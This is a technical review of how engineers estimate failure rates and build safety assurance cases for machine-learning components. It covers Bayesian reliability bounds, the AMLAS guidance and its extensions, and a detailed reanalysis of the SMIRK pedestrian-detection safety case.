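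The method was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, and on a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Each test compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate even though the test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the robot, it cut average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested it could harm reliability.

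The method therefore gives a lot of credit for consistent answers around known images, and a team should report the ordinary test error alongside its estimate. The main comparisons are with test error and an unweighted average over cells, so they cannot show how close the estimates come to failure rates in use. The method also assumes that the data follow the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify.

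### Adding evidence from operation

A wrong answer does less harm if the system detects it in time, and a perfect test result is weak evidence of how a component will perform if people use it outside its intended conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines both effects in one calculation.

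Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A safety violation occurs when it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a probability of at most 0.2% per sign, with 99.99% confidence. If the team has only test results, and 100,000 correctly labelled images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149 of them. Kläs and colleagues then add three further quantities:

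probability of a violation ≤ *t* × (1 − *s* − *d*) + *s* × (1 − *g*)

Here *t* is the upper limit that testing puts on the miss rate, *s* is the probability that the component is outside its scope, *d* is the share of misses a monitor catches in operation, and *g* is the share of out-of-scope uses the system detects. The formula counts every undetected out-of-scope use as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything the component was not meant for.

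Wrong labels affect the calculation through *t*. In the worst case, each wrong label causes a miss to go uncounted, so the team adds the share of wrong labels to the measured limit. The table shows how high the measured limit can be as the team includes each kind of evidence.

| Evidence in the calculation | Highest acceptable *t*, perfect labels | Highest acceptable *t*, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
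| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Outside the scope 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Satellite positioning detects 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% | 0.15% |

One wrong label in a thousand uses up half the original allowance. If the team relies on test results alone, the component must now miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. Removing the wrong labels would help this team as much as the monitor and the positioning check combined.

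The numbers are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues had yet to apply the method to a real system. The 30% for the monitor comes from a sample of about 200 misses, of which it caught 85. But 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 0.26% at this level of confidence, slightly above even the highest limit in the table, so the component would narrowly fail. A better component would miss less often, leaving the team fewer misses from which to judge the monitor.

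The overall confidence can also be lower than 99.99%. If the limit on misses and the limit on the monitor each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.02%. The probability of out-of-scope use rests partly on expert opinion, which has no such error rate. Kläs and colleagues ask for suitably pessimistic estimates, and they would leave advanced software for detecting unfamiliar inputs out of the calculation because there is no representative sample to test it on. Satellite positioning is an exception because the team can work out how reliably it detects that a car has left Germany.

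### When the examples are not independent

The formula for a test run with no failures assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a car collected 3,000 images on 30 drives, 100 on each, and the detector made no errors. If the images were independent, the team could claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. But if the detector tends to get either every image in a drive right or every image wrong, the team has in effect run only 30 tests, and can claim only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%.

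Most data fall somewhere in between. A rough correction for groups of equal size is

effective number of tests = number of images ÷ [1 + (images per drive − 1) × correlation]

The correlation between results within a drive is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. At a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 images give as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.1%. Adding images from the same drives would hardly lower it, so the team would need more drives. The images used to test SMIRK have the same problem. If a test run has no errors, the team also can't estimate the correlation from it, and has to use results from earlier versions of the component or a less severe kind of error.

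### An unknown or changing profile

If nobody knows how often fog occurs in use, reweighting can give only a range of error rates. The component with error rates of 1% in clear weather and 8% in fog will have an overall rate between those two values, whatever the mix. If weather records show that fog is present for at most half of the driving time, the worst case falls to 4.5%. A team that cannot establish the profile should state such a worst case instead of assuming that use will resemble the test set.

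Reweighting also corrects only one kind of distribution shift, a change in how common each slice is. If the factory installs a lamp with a bluer light, the scores for each slice may be wrong, and reweighting cannot correct them. The team then needs new tests, and it needs to monitor the system in operation to detect such changes.

### Failure rates too low to test

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower, at the same confidence, takes about ten times as many tests. For airliners, a common target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flying hours. To support that target with 95% confidence, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without such a failure. That would take more than 340,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or more than 340 years with a thousand.

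*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the classic argument that engineers may well build a sufficiently dependable system but cannot demonstrate its dependability by testing alone, because that would require an infeasible amount of failure-free operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while another acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

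The same arithmetic applies to road vehicles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that autonomous vehicles might aim for one fatal accident in ten billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles without a fatality to support. In 2020, they reported that Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads. Simulation can supply the miles more cheaply, but the claim then depends on how well the simulator reproduces rare accidents. Retraining produces a new component, so a strict assessor would start counting again from zero.

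### Conservative Bayesian inference

Test results are seldom the only evidence about a system, and Bayesian methods can take the other evidence into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. After a run without failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, so a convenient choice can add unjustified confidence.

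Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor makes two statements. One is a level of confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The other is a floor below which the rate cannot lie, for example because tyres burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors agree with these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. With no failures in *n* tests, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

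θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula places all the favourable probability at the goal, say a failure rate of 0.01%, and all the rest just above the claimed limit *p*, say 0.1%, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Tests without failure for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
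| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can reduce the number of tests to well below the 2,995 that the earlier method requires, while weak evidence increases it. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident that the system meets the stricter goal needs no tests, so the whole case depends on where that confidence came from.

With 80% prior confidence and a floor of one in a million, one failure in 1,731 tests reduces the worst-case confidence from 95% to about 2%. The drop is this large because the worst-case prior now puts the good systems at the floor, where a failure is almost impossible, so any failure counts strongly against them. To return to 95%, the team would need about 8,500 tests in total with no further failure.

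The method can therefore be far more demanding than the alternatives. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work by Zhao and colleagues, considers a claim that an autonomous vehicle's fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, implies that supporting this claim would take about five billion miles of driving, with about 43 fatalities expected at the claimed rate. If 43 fatalities occurred, the conservative method would require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods compared.

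Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much an apparently neutral prior can add to a reliability claim. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, a system that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three probabilities from the prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 demands without failure. The difference of more than 42,000 demands comes from the uniform prior's detailed shape, for which no assessor had evidence.

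They also identify situations in which no amount of testing is enough. If an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, and later successes never raise it. To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three ranges and evidence that the system is very reliable, though perhaps not perfect.

The calculations above assume independent tests with a constant failure rate, and even small departures from independence can greatly affect the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when prior evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can lower the conservative confidence. In an invented example, system A fails on 0.01% of tests, independently, while system B has a 0.2% chance of failing all its tests and a 99.8% chance of passing them all. A run of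 10,000 successes has a probability of 37% under A and 99.8% under B, so it favours B, even though B is less reliable. An assessor who cannot rule out B gains nothing from extending the run, and needs tests under fresh conditions or evidence about how the system fails.

Justified prior confidence is the hardest condition to meet for a learned component. Engineers cannot get it by reading the network's rules, and they cannot use the same test scores as both the prior evidence and the new results. Zhao and colleagues instead seek this confidence in the safety subsystems around the component, such as a simple monitor that stops the vehicle. Such a monitor may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means and account for how often similar verified systems later proved faulty. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will still be out of reach.

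## Building the argument from claims to evidence

A limit on how often a component fails is useful only to people who know which decision it supports. An assurance argument connects the limit to that decision. Engineers write the argument from the top down, starting with the claim the decision-makers need, then check from the bottom up that the evidence supports each claim.

### From a claim about the car to requirements on the detector

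The claim "The car is safe" is too broad to test. A bounded claim specifies the hazard, the conditions and the limit. An example is "On British roads without ice, at up to 40 miles an hour, the car drives past at most one stop sign in 1,000."

Suppose the limit is based on how well careful human drivers do and allows one missed stop sign in 20,000 miles. If the car meets 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it meets 1,000 in 20,000 miles and may miss one of them. This conversion from miles to signs assumes a density of 50 signs per 1,000 miles. In a city with 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the same car would miss one every 5,000 miles.

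The car also has to detect the sign early enough to stop. At 40 miles an hour, a car that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs about 64 metres to stop. If the detector has to work from 80 metres away, it has slightly less than a second to find the sign. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need about 160 metres, so the claim excludes ice.

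Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use this kind of reasoning to set three illustrative requirements for a detector that examines each frame of the car's video:

- It detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
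- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

As with the factory's thresholds, the engineers should record the assumptions about sign density, speed and braking beside the steps that rely on them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with gaps for the details of a particular system. Teams work through the stages while they develop the component and return to earlier ones when they find a problem.

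| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
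| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A selected model; internal test results; a log of decisions | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and log | The model satisfies each requirement |
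| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Results of tests on the complete system | The deployed component still satisfies its safety requirements |

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, and the scoping pattern records this as an assumption. If the hazard analysis overlooked temporary signs at roadworks, a team could complete all six stages for a car that does not respond to those signs.

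In stage 2 of the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with a single one, an average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision combines the share of signs the detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. The new requirement is too weak. A detector that always misses 10% of the signs but finds the rest without any false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes even though it misses twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do ask for a justification that the threshold satisfies the three original requirements, and trying honestly to write one should reveal the problem. Keeping a separate limit for each kind of error would avoid it, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure.

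The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed values form 1,728 combinations, and in stage 3 the team must find data for every viable one. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. In stage 4, the team starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck and records why it expects this to work. In stage 6, the car's computer needs a smaller software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer.

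The guidance on the deployment stage has changed since 2021. The original version has teams log the wrong inputs and outputs they expect and argue that the system can detect and tolerate them. The 2025 version instead has teams log their deployment assumptions and claim that they will manage any violations throughout the system's life. Teams would benefit from keeping both logs because they cover different problems.

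### Filling in the verification pattern

Phrases in curly brackets mark the gaps in a pattern. The top claim of the verification pattern is "{ML safety requirement} is satisfied", and a team makes one copy of the pattern for each requirement. For the stop-sign detector in fog, the argument might proceed as follows.

1. Replace the bracketed phrase with the full requirement, "The detector has an average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs when visibility is 100 metres or more."
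2. Support the claim that verification was independent of development. The verification log should record who held the images, who had access to them and when.
3. Choose testing, formal verification (mathematical proof) or both, and write down why. The pattern requires at least one.
4. For testing, attach the results to the claim that the detector passed. Then support two further claims, that the test images are sufficient to check the requirement's intent and that the test computer behaves like the one in the car.
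5. For formal verification, attach the proof. Then justify the translation of "fog" into mathematics, and show that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings.
6. Remove the branch for any method the team did not use. Keep the diamond symbol, which means "undeveloped", on every claim that still lacks support.

The test results fill only one circle on the testing branch. The supporting claims take more work, and the guidance does not develop those about the test computer and the mathematical model any further.

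It is easy to make mistakes when translating real fog into a test scale. In Paterson and colleagues' illustration, the detector meets its threshold up to a fog level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. This result is useful only if somebody can relate 0.5 to metres of visibility, perhaps by photographing signs in measured fog. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that proving a network tolerates small changes in pixel values gives little evidence of how well it copes with rain.

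### What "acceptably safe" means

Safety engineers use two kinds of criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One is a fixed target, such as the limit of one missed sign in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such targets on an existing system, on standards or on the views of people who know the setting well. The other kind requires the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so developers must keep reducing it until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth.

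With a fixed target, the argument depends on a measured failure rate and on claims that make the measurement believable, such as the claim that the test signs are a representative sample. The main evidence is a sealed test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit of one in 1,000, the car would have to stop at about 3,000 independent signs without a miss. This part of the argument depends very little on how the developers built the detector.

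An ALARP argument is mostly about how the team built the model. For each stage of development, it can include a claim that the team considered the available safety measures and adopted those worth their cost. The evidence is a record of what the team tried. For example, doubling the number of foggy training images might have cut misses by a third, while doubling it again cut them by only 1%. The team should take these figures from its validation data, because consulting the sealed test set after every change would make that set unreliable for checking whether the model meets its fixed target.

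A system can meet either criterion without meeting the other. If the best detector anyone can build misses one sign in 300, it may satisfy ALARP but not the target. A detector that misses one in 2,000 meets the target but fails ALARP if a €20 lens heater would prevent half of those misses. A case that uses both criteria therefore needs two branches under the top claim, and both must hold. Reviewers will probably find the ALARP branch harder to judge for machine learning, because there is little agreed evidence on how much each measure reduces risk.

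### From a test score to an acceptably safe car

The longest step in the argument goes from "the detector meets its threshold on the test data" to "the car is acceptably safe at stop signs". The engineers make it manageable by adding intermediate claims.

| Claim | What must also hold to get there from the previous row |
|---|---|
| The detector meets its threshold on the test images | |
| It would meet the threshold on new images from the stated conditions | The labels are right, the developers never used the images, and the images represent those conditions |
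| On the car, it finds nearly every stop sign in time | The car's camera and computer give the same results, and the missed frames are not concentrated on a few signs |
| The car stops at nearly every stop sign | The rest of the system acts on detections correctly, and the car stays within the stated conditions or a fallback takes over |
| The risk at stop signs is acceptable | The limit is justified, false detections are rare enough, and the hazard analysis is complete enough |

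AMLAS verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases, because the aim is to find realistic ways for the model to fail. This makes it harder to generalize from the test results to new images. The data are a covering sample, so a team with a fixed target also needs a representative sample, or slices it can reweight.

The detector's accuracy per frame doesn't determine how often the car stops at signs. Suppose the test contains 1,000 signs with 100 frames each, and the detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames, missing 5,000. If it misses five scattered frames of every sign, the car probably stops every time. If it misses every frame of 50 signs that are partly hidden by hedges, the car drives past one sign in 20 without stopping. The team should therefore also measure the share of signs that the detector finds early enough for the car to stop.

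False detections add up in a similar way. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-detection rate just below 1% allows almost 360 false stop signs an hour. If the car braked for each one, it would be undrivable and could cause rear-end collisions. The 1% limit makes sense only if the decision software ignores isolated detections. Even then, a red advertisement might look like a stop sign in many consecutive frames, so the team needs to test for long runs of false detections.

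Fallbacks can make up for a weak detector if they fail on different signs. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 100 and the car also has a map that lacks one sign in 20. If the two kinds of failure are independent, both fail for one sign in 2,000, which is within the limit. But the signs missing from the map may be mostly temporary ones, which are often dirty or badly placed. If the detector misses one in ten of those, both fail for one sign in 200, five times the limit, even though the detector's overall miss rate can still be one in 100. The most important evidence is therefore the detector's miss rate on signs missing from the map, which the team can measure only if the test data record whether each sign is on the map.

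People can also serve as a fallback. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that hands control back to the driver when the light falls below a stated level. This supports the safety claim only if the light sensor works and the driver is ready to take over. They warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, could leave a driver unprepared.

### A diagnosis system with good accuracy figures

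In medicine, developers often report that a model performs as well as doctors. Hawkins and colleagues give results for a system that examines patients for retinal disease and classifies them as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation-only. Its developers compared it with eight specialists. It classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times.

These figures seem to be strong evidence for using the system, but much of the argument is still unstated. The danger to a patient whom the model wrongly marks as routine depends on whether a clinician checks the referral and how long the patient waits for a routine appointment. The figures may not apply to a hospital with a different type of scanner. Somebody also has to decide whether matching a specialist is good enough.

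In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli developed an assurance case for a retinal diagnosis system. They wanted a reusable pattern that would clarify the clinical context as well as show that the system met or exceeded performance measures. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues extended this work in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They attach a separate confidence argument to each of six items: the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. The claim about the model, together with claims about integration, monitoring and updates, supports a claim about the whole system.

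A later case shows that an accuracy score can miss a hazard. Paterson and colleagues report that a team that applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered a new hazard during deployment. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A score based only on the diagnosis would count that result as correct.

### Reinforcement learning

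AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and its actions determine what it encounters next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The verification team withholds its plan from the developers, much as it would withhold verification images.

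They tried this version, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
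| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from a simplified mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle seemed to meet every requirement until the verifiers started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3, so the vehicle never reached deployment. This example shows well why verifiers need their own plan, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would still reach its goal in at least 60% of 1,000 missions about one time in ten. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages, so many missions could have exceeded the limit even in the random tests.

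The published formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first one requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the mistake is only in the write-up, but a reviewer could catch this kind of error by checking the justification for the translation into mathematics.

### AI systems in general and cars that take instructions

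In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues cover a much wider range of systems. From a review of 112 studies, they derive types of claims, arguments and evidence, and templates for combining them. Their four patterns deal with capabilities that developers discover only through evaluation, comparisons where no certain right answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds.

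The comparison pattern is useful when nobody can label the test data with confidence, because a team can instead argue that the new system adds no risk compared with current practice. The strength of this argument depends on the baseline, and Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may have formally certified the existing system. They apply their approach to one real case, an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

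*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, March 2026) covers cars controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) models, which combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language. One pattern is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling it to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Another is for arguing that the car carries out safe instructions. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the claim about rejection.

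One extension of the usual hazard analysis lists what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction in each of nine situations, such as overtaking or changing lanes. It does not assess the risk of these safe events, which seems a weakness because a cyclist may appear after the car has begun a safe manoeuvre. Test data should therefore pair the same instruction with both safe and dangerous traffic, and include some cases where the traffic changes during the manoeuvre.

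Yu and colleagues built a safety case for one system, SimLingo, running in a driving simulator. Of the three extensions, AMLAS-RL has the most detailed test results, and the approach for AI systems in general has the widest scope. The driving patterns address a hazard that AMLAS does not cover. The people who proposed each method also produced its demonstration.

### When a pattern becomes a form

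A pattern with every gap filled looks finished even if the entries are poor. Yu and colleagues' procedure illustrates the temptation to fill every gap. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the engineer finds a suitable solution in the system's documents and attaches it. The procedure has no separate step for a claim without suitable evidence, although Yu and colleagues do expect the claims to help reveal remaining safety deficits.

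The stop-sign example contains entries that a reviewer should question. One requirement is that the images represent what the car's own camera will see. The response is that the team used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. The example gives no evidence that the performance is comparable, which the team could check by photographing the same signs with both cameras. Another requirement is that every labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it. The response lists random checks of the boxes and staff training, but the training was about partly hidden vehicles.

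Such entries are a reason to use patterns carefully, but abandoning them would not supply the missing evidence. The retinal figures were presented without a pattern and left out more information. A pattern at least gives a reviewer a specific place to ask about the camera. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, and they recommend explicit patterns to reduce that danger. Picardi and colleagues point out that patterns alone specify neither the evidence a system needs nor how to produce it. AMLAS adds activities for producing evidence partly for this reason.

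Teams can also make careless entries harder to write. They can draft the top claim and the main hazards before opening the pattern, so that its headings do not limit what they think of. Before gathering each piece of evidence, they can note what result would count against the claim. A justification that would fit any other component equally well needs rewriting. A claim without evidence should keep the diamond that marks it as undeveloped, even on the day of the review.

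Experience so far suggests that the hardest work happens outside the argument diagram, such as defining the system's scope and safety requirements. These were a significant challenge for a team that applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that it leads to better safety decisions than working without it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it through case studies, and their open questions include how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements.

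## A complete safety case worked through

SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, runs only in a simulator. Its developers have published the code, about 185 GB of labelled images and a complete safety case for the learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe this was the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not help invent the method. The detector is now dated, but the case is still worth studying because an outsider can trace a claim to the image counts and redo the arithmetic.

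The case covers only the learned component. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, assumes that the development around that component meets ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, and warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### An empty road and two hazards

Borg and colleagues kept the conditions of use close to ideal so they could finish a whole case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even this small domain required all 34 AMLAS documents, data sets and test reports.

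When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the contents of the box to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds pictures accurately only if they resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the box contains something unfamiliar, and SMIRK ignores the detection. A few hand-written rules also reject physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

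A hazard workshop identified two ways this could hurt someone. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. That can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking. It can only cancel detections, so it never reduces the number of missed pedestrians, and it adds to that number whenever it wrongly rejects a real one.

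### One requirement and the data behind it

One of SMIRK's requirements is that the component miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image. Borg and colleagues adapted this limit from earlier research rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of accidents. Most of their other targets come from AMLAS and from an earlier safety case for pedestrian detection at crossings. Borrowed targets make the results easy to compare with previous work, but they do not explain why a 7% miss rate would be safe. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats valid safety-related metrics as crucial evidence for requirements of this kind, and SMIRK's case provides little such evidence.

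A traceability table links the 7% limit to a single data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian found in the conditions of use. The developers took the types from the simulator's catalogue, which has eight suitable human figures. They derived three slices for testing from the data requirement: men, women and children. They derived another slice, pedestrians within 50 metres, from the limit. Further slices cover pedestrians who are distant, running, walking or partly outside the picture.

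A second requirement applies to the same images. The component must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. The developers added this requirement after a formal inspection of the specification.

### Eight figures in three data sets

Each of the eight figures goes through the same 616 scenarios, which makes 4,928 pedestrian scenarios in total. In 280 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left, covering every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. Another 280 repeat these crossings from the right, and in the remaining 56 the figure moves along the road, towards the car or away from it. The developers added 100 scenarios with five plain geometric shapes, 20 for each, to represent objects that should not trigger the brakes. A camera on a stationary car records ten images a second.

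| Data set | Pedestrian figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in more than one set. This is stricter than splitting the data by scenario, because the networks cannot score well merely by recognising a figure from training. Semcon, an engineering company, led the training, while engineers from a separate company, Infotiv, led the verification.

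Because of the strict split, no single set contains every type of pedestrian, although the three sets together do. The training images include neither a child nor a construction worker.

The scenarios also don't cover the full range of speeds in the data requirements, which specify pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripted speeds start at one metre per second, so nobody stands still in any of the 4,928 scenarios. Borg and colleagues consider the requirement met because the boxes around the pedestrians vary in shape, which indicates walking and running. That variation is not evidence of standing, which they describe elsewhere as difficult for some detection systems. Only the later tests of the whole system include stationary pedestrians.

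### What the anomaly detector costs

To score an image, the developers compare the detector's box with the true box around the pedestrian. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A result of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection, and anything lower counts as a false positive. An image that shows a pedestrian but gets no box counts as a miss.

The internal test data has 139,526 images, and the verification data has 208,884. The table gives the results for the detector alone and for both networks together.

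| Measure | Requirement | Internal test: detector alone | Internal test: both networks | Verification: detector alone | Verification: both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, all distances | None | 711 | 20 | 990 | 533 |
| Misses, all distances | None | 191 | 212 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
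| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On the internal test, the anomaly detector removes 691 false positives and turns only 21 correct detections into misses. Most engineers would accept that trade, since a driver can compensate more easily for a missed pedestrian than for sudden braking caused by a false positive.

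The pedestrian detector needs the anomaly detector more than its false-positive rate suggests. Subtracting the images of the two pedestrian figures from the total leaves about 1,000 images of spheres and cones, and the pedestrian detector alone drew a box on 688 of them. The published rate within 80 metres is only 0.42% because it is calculated over a test set in which 97% of the images show pedestrians. The same network would have a far higher rate on a road with more traffic cones and fewer people. With the anomaly detector switched on, the system accepted no sphere or cone as a pedestrian in either data set.

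The trade-off was much worse in verification. The anomaly detector removed 457 false positives but also 2,762 correct detections, about six for every false positive.

### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements in verification. The miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, less than half the limit. They looked more closely at children, whom they call the most troublesome slice, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. Most misses of children occurred more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels and the limits do not apply.

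The paper does not report the equivalent rate for the construction worker, but its tables allow an estimate. He is the only man in the verification data, so the results for men are his results. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. Including the few images of him that the detector had already missed, he accounts for about 2,600 of the 2,927 misses within that range. All three figures go through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the roughly 92,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 8.5% of his images.

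| Figure in the verification data | Misses added by the anomaly detector | Miss rate within 50 m, both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 13 | At most 0.3% (estimate) |
| Child | 203 | 0.81% |
| Construction worker | 2,546 | About 8.5% (estimate) |
| All three | 2,762 | 3.2% |

Whether this breaks the requirement depends on whether the 7% limit applies to the average or to each type of pedestrian. The component meets the limit on average over the verification data. But the limit traces back to a data requirement about types of pedestrians, and the inspected specification requires detection regardless of the pedestrian's appearance. Borg and colleagues also applied the limit to children separately. If it applies to each type, the component fails for construction workers, who are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

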